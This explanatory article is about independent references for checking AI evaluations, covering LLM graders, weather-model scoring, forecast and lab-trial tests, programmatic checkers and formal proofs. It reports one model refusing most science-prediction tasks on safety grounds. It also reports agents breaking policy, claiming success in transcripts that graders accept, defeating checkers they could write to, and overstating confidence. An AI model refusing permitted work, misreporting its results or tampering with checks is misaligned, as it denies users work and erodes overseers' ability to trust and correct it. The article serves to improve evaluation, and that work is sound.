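# Independent references for checking learned systems in AI evaluation

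## What makes a reference independent

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks and report how often it succeeds. Scoring is easy when each task has one short answer. It is slow and expensive when the output is an essay or an hour of clicking through websites, so evaluators tend to hand the scoring to a second model, called the grader. The grader is usually a large language model (LLM) with written instructions, and many papers call it an LLM judge. Both models are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data. An independent reference is an answer that the system being checked did not produce, influence or learn from.

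Without an independent reference, a grader's mistake can go unnoticed. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran language-model agents in a simulated airline and a simulated shop. In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy forbids the cancellation, but the agent cancels anyway. The conversation ends politely, and the grader, which is given the transcript, passes the episode. The simulation also has a stored answer, the state the database should end up in, and comparing the actual database with it shows that the agent failed. A company that runs such an agent with real customers usually has no stored answer, so it would count the episode as a success without having checked either the agent or the grader.

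Episodes like this one were common. Of the 2,160 episodes Im ran, 1,007 failed the database comparison, and the grader passed 929 of those. When run twice on the same episode, the grader gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the database comparison 56.2% of the time. In a sample of 120 episodes, human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes to the database. The grader passed all 11, whether or not its instructions included the policy document. The strongest grader Im tried passed 6 of the 11 without the document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

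The same problem affects headline scores for web-browsing agents. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines the grader that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. In two sets of human-labeled runs, the grader passed 45% and 60% of the runs that people had failed. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 90.6% on the benchmark with that grader and 71.0% with a stricter one that the researchers built. The stricter grader is also a learned system, so 71.0% is only a better-supported estimate of the agent's true success rate.

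An evaluator can use a reference to check either the model under test or the grader. To check the model, the evaluator scores each output against the reference, which requires a reference for every task. To check the grader, the evaluator compares a sample of its verdicts with the reference and calculates a pair of error rates, which can sometimes be used to correct the larger automated score. Im did both, scoring all 2,160 episodes against the stored database state and then using human labels on 120 of them to test every automatic method, including the database comparison. That comparison agreed with the human labels of task success about 82% of the time, much more often than the grader's 58%, but its results are still open to question.

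### Older versions of the problem

Metrology, the science of measurement, dealt with this problem long before AI did. A shopkeeper trusts a scale because someone adjusted it against test weights, and trusts the weights because someone compared them with better ones, and so on up to a national standard. Each comparison is a calibration. *Metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a result as traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. NIST, the American standards institute, has adopted this definition and leaves other organisations to establish the traceability of their own results. A grader validated only by its agreement with another grader has no such chain to a reference. The JCGM entry adds that even a traceable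 result may contain mistakes.

In diagnostic medicine, researchers test how well a quick test works by comparing it with a reference standard, the most reliable procedure available, such as a biopsy. Preferably, the pathologist has not seen the quick test's result. In software testing, a test oracle is the mechanism that determines whether a run of a program passed, and the oracle problem is how to know what the right output was. Im takes these two software testing terms from Barr and colleagues (2015) and observes that benchmarks have an oracle but deployed services mostly do not.

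### Four questions that test independence

Independence is always independence from something. A label can be independent of the model under test and quite dependent on the grader. For any pair of system and reference, four questions bring out most of the trouble:

1. Did the system train on the reference?
2. Did the same model, or a related one, produce the reference?
3. Can the system alter the evidence?
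4. Do the reference and the system share a source of error?

A model trained on a benchmark's answers can score well by recalling them, even if it can't do the tasks. Graders have a similar but less obvious problem, because people adjust a grader's instructions until it agrees well with labelled examples. Rosset and colleagues developed their grader over 32 experiments, using 140 runs that in-house experts had labelled. The grader passed 1% of the runs that people had failed in that set, compared with 8% in a set of 106 runs that outside contractors labelled. The tasks also differed, so tuning may not explain the whole difference, but 8% is the safer figure to expect elsewhere. When the researchers let an AI agent take over the tuning, they had a second agent check each revision for test examples copied into the instructions.

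Common authorship is easiest to see in chip design, where engineers test a new circuit description by comparing its behaviour with that of a trusted "golden" version. Some automated pipelines have no golden version and ask a language model to write a substitute, called a "silver" reference. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one model process wrote both the circuit and the silver reference, a mismatch could be a fault in either. A match doesn't rule out a fault, since both could contain the same one. Evaluators end up with this arrangement because it is convenient. *GREP* (2026), which scores computer-generated rooms, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader for all its reported results, and GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the systems it scores. The paper lists this as a limitation, and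 its trial of a second grader covered only six scenes. In Im's experiment, one small model served as the grader, the simulated customer and one of the two agents.

Independence also depends on the evidence a grader uses. An agent writes half of its own transcript, including the closing message that announces success, so a grader that trusts that message is scoring the agent's account of its work. Rosset and colleagues therefore let screenshots override anything the agent claims. The airline's agent could change the database, but that change was what was being tested, and the agent could not change the stored answer. Laboratory science has less trouble with this. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that nature is honest, meaning that an experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the experimenter.

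People can be influenced too. The contractors in the web study labelled each run twice, first without seeing the grader's verdict and then with its verdict and scores. Their agreement with the grader on whether the task had succeeded rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all the changed labels went from success to failure, after the grader's output showed something the person had missed, so the later labels may well be more accurate. But they are no longer independent of the grader, so 0.39 is the right measure of its agreement with people who haven't seen its output. Im avoided this problem by withholding all automatic verdicts from the annotators.

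Shared error is the hardest of the four to see, because two systems can have different makers and still go wrong in the same places. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from three companies as graders on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The researchers calculate an effective number of graders, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models, *r* was 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Ten weaker graders, made by prompting five open models in two ways each, had an *r* of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. The effective number measures how much the extra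 votes reduce statistical uncertainty, and does not mean that some three or four of the ten would do as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine graders from seven model families, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member.

A grader without a reference compares an answer with the one it would have given, so it marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this led each grader to inflate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and to mark down stronger models.

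### Three sources, and a property that has none

References that do well on these questions tend to come from one of three sources. The first is a measurement of something in the world. If a forecast gives 14 degrees for noon tomorrow, a thermometer at noon gives the temperature regardless of the forecast. The second is a checker, an ordinary program that decides pass or fail from evidence. A few lines of code can confirm that a completed sudoku obeys the rules, even if they can't solve one. Im's simplest method was a checker that compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change took place, and it caught all 11 forbidden changes. The third source is planted cases, which evaluators create themselves. For example, an editor who slips ten misspellings into a page before sending it to a proofreader knows where those ten are because she put them there.

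Much of the evidence about graders rests instead on human labels. People's judgments are usually independent of the model, but people are slow and they disagree. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, needed an estimated 200 hours of human work to label the output of five models on 366 student programs. Im's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but only 0.31 on whether it had complied with the policy, even after meeting to agree on the criteria. A human label on a question like that is a second opinion and has less authority than a physical measurement.

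Some properties, called constructs, have no physical counterpart for an instrument to measure. A thermometer can check the forecast of 14 degrees, but no instrument can detect whether a model intended to mislead a user. Even if the false sentence and the user's mistaken belief are on record, an evaluator has to infer the intention from the model's outputs or internal workings, and someone else can accept the same evidence and infer carelessness. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) contrasts length and temperature with AI attributes such as capability and risk, which evaluators know only through indirect indicators, much as psychologists infer extraversion from questionnaires.

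A laboratory can test a person's blood group, even though blood groups, like yes-or-no answers, have no size or order. So the yes-or-no form of the question is not what makes it hard. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) calls such categories nominal properties and notes that the international vocabulary of metrology does not yet define how to state uncertainty about them. That gap includes every pass-or-fail label in AI evaluation.

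### Reading a grader's errors from a table

Suppose a grader scores 100 answers, and an independent reference then determines whether each one is correct. The grader is meant to find errors, so a wrong answer counts as a positive case.

| | Answer is wrong | Answer is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags an error | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grader passes the answer | 8 | 88 | 96 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

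Prevalence is the true share of positive cases, here 10 in 100. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the grader marks positive, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative, here 88 of 90, or 98%. The grader and the reference agree on 90 answers (2 + 88), so a developer could truthfully report 90% agreement for a grader that misses four out of five errors. A grader that passed every answer would also reach 90% agreement.

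Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, reveals some of this. It is 0.24 for the grader in the table and 0 for the rubber stamp. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as graders and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model.

The table is invented, but its figures are similar to what Jain and colleagues measured when they had 14 models grade feedback on faulty student programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback, which is a specificity above 96% and a sensitivity below 25% if invalid feedback is the positive case, as it is here. (The researchers count valid feedback as positive, so their labels are reversed.) Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the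 valid feedback.

Low sensitivity distorts the score most when the model under test gets worse. The grader in the table reports 96% correct when the truth is 90%. If half the answers were wrong and the grader's two rates stayed the same, it would report 89%, so a 40-point fall in accuracy would lower the score by only 7 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes the extreme case, in which a grader that marks everything correct reports 100% whatever the true figure is.

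Agreement also depends on how common failures are, so an agreement figure from one set of tasks is a poor guide to agreement on another. Measured against the database comparison, the grader in the airline and shop study had a sensitivity of 8% and a specificity of 99%. Its agreement was only 56% because nearly half the episodes were failures. With the same two rates, agreement would have been a respectable 89% if a tenth of the episodes had been failures.

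Graders can also be too strict. *PROBE* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on 207 cases in which an agent might have broken a policy. People found violations in 42 of them. The grader flagged 38 of those 42, a sensitivity of 90%, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases in which people found no violation.

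## Checking predictions against physical measurements and later events

A prediction is easier to check than most outputs, because sooner or later someone can measure the thing it was about. The procedure is much the same whether a system predicts tomorrow's temperature or the yield of a chemical reaction:

1. Name the quantity exactly, with its place, time and unit.
2. Find an instrument that measures it and that the system never learned from.
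3. Hold the readings back until the predictions are final.
4. Estimate the instrument's own error.
5. Score every system against the same readings.

Weather forecasting is a good field for following these steps. AI forecasts now rival the leading physics-based ones, and thousands of stations record the actual weather. Researchers have also documented what happens when evaluators skip a step.

### Reanalysis and the circular score

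Instruments measure the atmosphere only in some places. To estimate its full state on a past day, meteorologists run a physical model of the atmosphere and repeatedly correct it with that day's observations. The result, called a reanalysis, gives the temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a global grid, including points where nobody measured anything. The standard reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It draws on more than ten million observations a day, but its values are still model output and contain the model's errors.

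Nearly all AI weather models learn from ERA5, and their developers usually test them on it too. They test on years held out of training, so a model can't score well by memorizing the answers, but it can still score well while repeating ERA5's errors. Suppose ERA5 puts a plain at 29 degrees on days when the true temperature is 30. A model trained on ERA5 will learn to forecast 29 there, and that forecast will count as correct when tested against later years of ERA5. Comparing the forecast with a thermometer reading from the plain would reveal the one-degree error.

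*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) compared 2022 forecasts for India from seven AI models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS, with readings from 458 ground stations. For temperature and wind, the average error was 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. For forecasts 15 days ahead, it was about twice as large.

The errors also varied with the training data. Most of the models came closest to ERA5. Aurora, which was trained on a mixture of sources, came closest to HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. GraphCast, which had some extra training on HRES, came closest to ERA5 for forecasts up to a day ahead and to HRES for longer ones. All seven models were furthest from the station measurements.

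Part of the gap comes from a difference in scale rather than from inherited error. A value in ERA5 is an average over a square about 25 kilometres across, while a station measures one spot, perhaps in a valley or beside a runway. Even a perfect forecast for the square would differ somewhat from the station's reading. The 15–45% gap includes both this mismatch and the errors the models learned from ERA5, so it is an upper limit on how much the circular test overstated their accuracy.

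### Scoring a system against its own analysis

Every weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. Physics-based systems have traditionally produced it, but several teams have now trained AI systems to do so. If a team scores its forecasts against later analyses from its own system, the score will look better than it should. In *HealDA*, a paper named after their AI analysis system, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) scored the same forecasts against the system's own analyses and against a reference from outside it.

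They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole range of outcomes in a forecast with what happened. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast of a single value the CRPS is the absolute error. The table gives the CRPS in degrees for one-day-ahead forecasts of the temperature two metres above the ground.

| Forecasting system | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against its own analysis |
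|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| AI forecast started from HealDA | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Huracan, a rival AI system | not reported | 0.23 |

Changing the reference cut the measured error of the same ECMWF and HealDA forecasts by about a quarter and eliminated HealDA's small lead. Huracan's 0.23 is not clearly better than 0.30, because the two figures use different references and Huracan's is for a different year.

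An AI system's own analysis can be easy for a forecast to match because AI systems tend to blur fine detail. Suppose four neighbouring towns are at 10, 14, 10 and 14 degrees, and a blurred analysis puts all four at 12. A forecast of 12 for every town has no error against the analysis but an error of 2 degrees against each town's thermometer. According to Gupta and colleagues, this effect can shift a comparison by a day of forecast skill in favour of the system with the blurrier reference. Traditional forecasting took about a decade to improve that much. Gupta and colleagues developed HealDA, which competes with Huracan, so they have an interest in making this point, but they also attribute part of HealDA's apparent accuracy near the surface to smoothing.

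Timing can also distort a comparison. An analysis for midnight may include observations from several hours later, which a forecaster working at midnight would not have had. A forecast started from such an analysis has an advantage, and the *HealDA* paper estimates that differences in this advantage add 12 hours or more of apparent skill. The paper compares forecasts started from HealDA and ERA5 only at times of day when both analyses include observations from equally far past the analysis time.

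In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking of models on a set of forecasts for 2020. For their main test, on record-breaking weather in 2022, they therefore scored every system against both ERA5 and the starting state of HRES. On the more extreme heat records, the AI models' lead over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble largely held under both references.

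Both of those references come from ECMWF's models, and one of the AI systems, WeatherNext 2, had trained on both. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on heat in 2022 and added station readings, against which the AI models stayed ahead. Changing the reference doesn't always change the ranking, but an evaluator can only find out by trying a second one, preferably with different faults.

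### Holding back stations, and holding back instruments

Developers can avoid some of ERA5's faults by training on station readings directly, but the stations are then no longer an independent reference unless the developers set some aside. Google did this for its own model, as Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *WeatherNext 3*. They permanently kept a random 5% of land stations out of training, and the version they tested was trained on no data from after 2023. They scored it on 2024 readings from airport stations in the held-out group, so the test covered places and dates absent from training.

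In short-range forecasts, WeatherNext 3's temperature error at these stations was up to 30% lower than its predecessor's and up to 40% lower than the error of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The model did only a few percent better at stations it had trained on, which suggests it had learned more than the quirks of individual sites. These are the developer's own figures, but the test design is sound, and an outside group could repeat the test with its own stations.

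A model can also learn the systematic errors of a whole type of instrument, and testing it on held-out readings from the same instruments won't reveal them. WeatherNext 3 makes two separate rain forecasts, one trained on IMERG, NASA's satellite-based rainfall estimate, and the other on Google's own estimate. The forecast trained on IMERG scores better than the other when tested against IMERG, but worse when tested against ground-based radar in the United States.

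The advantage of the forecast trained on Google's estimate over earlier global models also depends on the reference. Its error is up to 60% lower than theirs against IMERG, up to 30% lower against radar, and up to 10% lower against rain gauges. The gauge figures cover 24 hours of rain and the others cover 6, so the three aren't strictly comparable. Still, the advantage is largest against the only reference used in training. Rasp and colleagues point out that IMERG is not independent of their model, since a single network trained on all the data together produces both rain forecasts. They report results against all three references because all rainfall products contain errors and the products often disagree. The radar and gauge references are not fully independent of each other either, because the makers of the radar product calibrate it against gauges.

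### What instrument error does to a comparison

Measurements contain errors too, and what these do to a comparison depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose each reading equals the true value plus some noise, which averages zero and has nothing to do with the forecast. Then:

average of (forecast − reading)² = average of (forecast − truth)² + variance of the noise

Measurement noise adds the same amount to every system's score. Say model A has a true mean squared error of 1, model B has one of 2, and the noise adds 2. The measured errors are then 3 and 4, so A is still ahead, but its error looks 25% lower than B's when it is really 50% lower. Collecting more readings makes the ranking more certain but doesn't correct the percentage. To correct it, the evaluator has to estimate the noise separately and subtract it. For example, the station readings used to check WeatherNext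 3's wind forecasts are so noisy that even short-range forecasts have a large error, and the extra error that builds up over the following days looks small by comparison.

Systematic error is worse than random error because it can change the ranking of models. If a rain gauge catches only 90 of every 100 millimetres that fall, a model that correctly forecasts 100 appears to predict too much rain, while a model that forecasts 92 looks almost perfect. More readings from the same kind of gauge make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

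Something like this may have happened in India, where the AI models in *MAUSAM* forecast slightly more rain than the gauges recorded. Gupta and colleagues suspect the gauges are at fault, since they can lose water to wind and splashing and are too sparse in places. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If evaluators blame the gauges whenever the readings differ from the forecast, they can no longer use the gauges to check the model. It would be better to measure the shortfall without using any forecast, for instance by placing a wind-shielded gauge next to an ordinary one.

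However, some findings hold even when the instrument may be inaccurate. Compared with the gauge readings for 2024, the models forecast too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Gauges that under-read can't explain the shortfall in heavy rain, because any heavy rain they missed would make the true shortfall larger.

The locations of the instruments also matter. WeatherNext 3 learned from roughly 5,000 airport stations and, in 2024, about 15,000 stations in denser local networks, most of them in Europe and North America. An average over all stations therefore mostly reflects those regions. The developers noticed strong biases in forecasts for the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans, so they added 2,000 artificial stations at random locations to each hour of training data, with values from ERA5 or HRES. This greatly reduced the biases without worsening the scores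 at held-out stations.

A random sample of stations has the same gaps as the network it comes from, so the held-out 5% was unlikely to reveal a problem in the Himalayas. An evaluator can report results for regions with few stations separately, or make no claim about them. Filling the gaps with ERA5 may be reasonable in training, but doing so in the test would make the score circular again.

Data cleaning can also make a station benchmark depend on ERA5. Sensors break, and one station sometimes appears in a database under several names, so someone has to decide which readings to keep. Jin, Weyn and colleagues (2024) built the *WeatherReal* station benchmark to avoid relying on ERA5, but still used ERA5 for part of the cleaning. Their program compares each station's temperature and pressure with ERA5 over a year and flags readings that lie abnormally far from it. Many of those are probably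 faults. But a real pocket of cold air would look much the same, and deleting those readings would hide one of the worst errors of a model trained on ERA5. Comparing a station with its neighbours avoids this problem.

### Answers that nobody has yet

The surest way to test a system on answers it hasn't seen is to ask before the answers are public. Structural biologists have done this since 1994 in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organisers publish the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out or are about to, and teams submit predicted shapes before the measured ones are published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. Biologists accepted the result quickly, partly because leaked answers were not a plausible explanation.

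*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks predictions against the results of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In one task, an AI agent reads descriptions of 13 chemical reactions that differ only in one additive and ranks them by how much product each yielded. It has eight hours, a computer and web access. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, holds the measured yields and calculates the rank correlation between the agent's ranking and the measured one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

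The researchers tested 12 models in 13 set-ups on 100 tasks from published papers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average, 0.478, but it refused most tasks on safety grounds, so its average covers only 44. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431. In the median run, the agent put 64% of experiment pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

An agent could look up or remember the results of a published paper. The researchers forbade this and recorded every run. In 110 of the 1,300 runs, a search or download returned something that identified the source paper. Those runs scored slightly higher than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. To avoid this problem, the researchers added 16 tasks from unpublished experiments. Twelve of the 13 set-ups beat random ranking on these tasks, and average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 among the set-ups that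 completed at least nine of them.

The agents' scores depended heavily on which property they had to predict. Every set-up scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking a group of battery electrolytes by conductivity, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking the same electrolytes by the range of voltages they tolerate. An overall average hides this difference, and a test of conductivity alone would miss it.

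The measurements also revealed a shared error that a panel of agents could not have found. On the published tasks, the agents' rankings correlated at 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measured results. One cause was that when experiments differed in a number such as temperature or concentration, the agents tended to rank them in order of that number more often than the real results followed it. The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 63 reports where an agent stated the score it expected, the expected score was 0.20 too high on average and almost unrelated to the actual score.

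Tu and colleagues chose the published experiments partly by how well GPT-6 Astra had done on them in trial runs, so a different selection could have raised or lowered the average scores. They didn't use any model's scores to choose the unpublished experiments, so those results are better evidence of how well agents predict new findings, although 16 tasks are too few to rank the models.

### Forecasts and the events that settle them

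When a system forecasts a public event, it can't have seen the outcome because the event hasn't been decided yet. The system gives a probability that the event will happen by a certain date, and evaluators score the forecast once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Testing on past events is faster, but the system may have read about the outcome in training, or may find it through a web search that returns later articles.

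Google tested WeatherNext 3 in the stricter way. The model's training data ended on June 30, 2026, and the test covered July 1 to August 11. In the first week of each forecast, its error for conditions higher up in the atmosphere was about 10% lower than that of ECMWF's AI ensemble. But the developers scored the two systems against slightly different analyses, made from the same raw data, so this comparison lacked a common reference. They also scored both systems against the same held-out ground stations, where WeatherNext 3's error for wind speed was about 5% lower. The developers acknowledge that six weeks of one summer is a small sample.

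Judging forecasters only on the most dramatic outcomes, picked out once the results are known, can be badly misleading. Suppose one forecaster always gives the correct average of what might happen, while another predicts a heatwave every day. On the days that turn out hottest, the first forecaster's predictions will nearly always have been too low, and the second forecaster will seem very accurate.

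An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues examined record-breaking days and concluded that AI models struggle to predict conditions beyond those they trained on. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that the study tested models whose forecasts are close to an average, and that even a perfect average would underestimate the extremes on days chosen because they broke records. Their own test used the local records for 1979–2021 as thresholds and scored every forecast for 2022, whether or not a record was broken, so that false alarms counted as well as misses. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on record heat and cold at almost every forecast range.

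Wessel and colleagues make the same objection to the earlier evidence. In their own test, between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every simulation in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. An ensemble that always predicted extreme heat would do well on this measure, so the test also compares the number of records predicted over the year with the number that occurred. For WeatherNext 2, the two numbers were close.

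### A laboratory trial with novices

Most safety evaluations have no physical measurement to check against, but some concern a physical result. One worry is that language models could help untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work. Evaluators often study this with written questions, such as why an experiment failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together stand in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic code, and the trial measured whether their procedures worked.

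Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a real effect in either direction. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with a model to 6 points higher, and 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The single tasks had more successes, so their results are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

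A written test can establish that a model knows a protocol, and perhaps that a novice can repeat it, but it can't show whether the novice keeps the cells free of contamination, or notices a failed step and asks the model about it. The model's score also doesn't show how far people get without the model, which the trial measured with its second group.

A laboratory trial takes months, and the models change in the meantime. These participants used models from mid-2025, so the result is evidence about how much those models helped novices. It can't be carried over to the more capable models of late 2026.

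## Writing and certifying a program that checks results

A program can check many kinds of output within seconds, although a weather forecast can't be checked until the weather has happened. An AI agent that fixes a bug leaves changed code, and one that issues a refund leaves a changed database. A checker applies fixed rules to this evidence to determine pass or fail, and anyone can read the rules and run them again. But a person or a language model has to write those rules, and audits have found errors in many published checkers, including some used to produce well-known benchmark scores.

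### What a checker can read

Most checkers read one of four kinds of evidence. The table lists them from hardest to easiest for the agent to falsify.

| Evidence | How an agent could falsify it | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Exploit a fault in the proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| The final state of files or a database | Make a change that looks like the right one to the checker | How the agent got there and what it told the user |
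| Tests re-run on the agent's code | Write code that works only on the tested inputs | Every input that no test covers |
| The agent's transcript | Write a false sentence | Whether anything happened |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check on a similar principle, with formal proof first, executable tests second and a model's own opinion last. An automatic test ranks above an expert's reading because an agent's write-up can mislead the expert. The list has no separate place for checking a database's final state. That check ranks above re-run tests here because the tests run code that the agent wrote, while comparing two sets of records doesn't. The order assumes that the agent can't tamper with the checker. Researchers have defeated checkers that ran where the agent could write, so a checker should run where the agent has no access.

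An agent can report a cancellation it never made, so a checker should give the final state priority over the transcript. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which a language model writes checkers for agents' tasks. Under the system's instructions, if the final state can settle a requirement, nothing in the transcript can overturn the result. The checker uses the transcript only for what the state can't show, such as whether the agent told a customer about a fee. If no available evidence bears on a requirement, the model must leave it untested rather than invent a test.

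One banking task shows the effect of the priority rule. The agent has to verify a customer's identity before dealing with her credit cards. In one version of the run, the researchers removed the step that records the verification but kept the rest of the conversation, including the customer's date of birth. A checker written without the priority rule passed this run because it accepted a conversation about identity details in place of the database record. Veritas's checker required the record and failed the run.

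*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records, relies on the transcript instead. Of its 300 tasks, 150 involve writing to a record. The simulation replies to each write request with a success message, but no code in the benchmark carries out the request. The checker then treats that message as evidence of the write. In 60 of the writing tasks, it reads only the transcript. In the other 90, it also consults the simulated records, but never to see whether the write took effect.

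The benchmark's paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agents aren't told about it. The 12 models it tested scored between 0% and 71% on the writing tasks. No record changed in any of the runs, so those scores measure only whether a model composed the right request, which is still useful to know.

Even the final state is only as reliable as the tools that write it. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes a tool for adding data to a phone line. According to the tool's documentation, the line must be active, but the code that checks this is disabled, so the tool also adds data to suspended lines and bills for it. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs in which the agent adds data to a suspended line. The benchmark passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them with a repaired one. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended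 line, so the experiment shows that the fault can reverse a verdict but does not show that this happens often.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean lets people write a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms by an allowed rule. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so evaluators can accept a proof that passes even if it came from a language model they don't trust. For questions that mathematics can settle, this check is the strongest reference available to them.

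The guarantee covers only the statement as written. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a withdrawal take an account below zero, and someone formalises this as "for any balance *b* and withdrawal *w*, *b* − *w* is at least 0". If *b* and *w* are natural numbers, subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 50 − 80 is 0. The statement is then true for every withdrawal, and the proof takes one line. The proof is valid, but it shows nothing about the bank's software, which may still pay out $80 from an account that holds $50.

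Ding and colleagues therefore grade the two parts of such a result separately. They rank an accepted proof at the top and the translation of the informal claim into a formal statement in the lower half, because the translation often depends on a learned scorer or on the model's own judgment.

Evaluators can test a translation on cases where they know the answer. In the bank example, a balance of 50 and a withdrawal of 80 are enough to show that the translation is wrong, because the property the bank cares about fails but the formal statement holds. Someone who knows the subject should also read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than its proof.

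Simulations have the same problem. A simulation of heat flow that leaves out a heat source can still run and produce a plausible picture. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, asked three language models to write input files for MOOSE, an engineering simulator, and let them use error messages to repair the files. Depending on the model, 39–40% of the 220 cases ran but departed substantially from the intended physics, and only 35–43% ran and matched it closely. A case could count as running if no error appeared in the first two seconds, so some of these simulations may have failed later.

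Song and colleagues could measure this without a grader because the main parts of a MOOSE file correspond to terms in the equations. An ordinary program can rebuild the equations from the file and compare them with those in an expert's version. A real user wouldn't have an expert's version, so for feedback the researchers compared the file with a list of equations that the model had drawn up from the task description. With this feedback, the share of files that ran with the wrong physics fell to 28–31%. If the model misread the task when making the list, the comparison could not catch the mistake.

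### Choosing the checks

A good checker accepts every correct solution, including those its author didn't think of, and rejects everything else. Veritas instructs the model to check the outcomes a task requires, not the method, and to use the loosest comparison that still separates correct results from incorrect ones. For example, a test can require a certain type of error without requiring an exact message.

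Sometimes the task description leaves out a rule that the checker needs. In one airline task, a silver member books a basic-economy flight and asks for her full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one bag, but the model writing the checker didn't have access to the policy. It found no bags on any existing basic-economy reservation and inferred that the allowance was zero, although passengers can book fewer bags than they are allowed. Its checker therefore marked the correct booking as wrong.

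Veritas gives the model a library of rules drawn from other tasks. With this library, the same model found that a silver member flying economy gets two bags, and inferred that basic economy probably allows one fewer. This was correct, but partly a guess. An evaluator who has the policy should give it to whoever writes the checker.

Guessing the answer to the task itself is riskier. In a biology task, agents had to predict which positions in six proteins carry an unnamed feature. Two models built their own predictions into their checkers. The predictions were wrong, so both checkers rejected the reference solution, the only correct one in the test set. Veritas's checkers tested little more than the format and whether each position held the right type of amino acid. They gave the right verdict on all seven solutions in the test set, but they would also pass many wrong answers in the right format,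 and the test set contained none of those.

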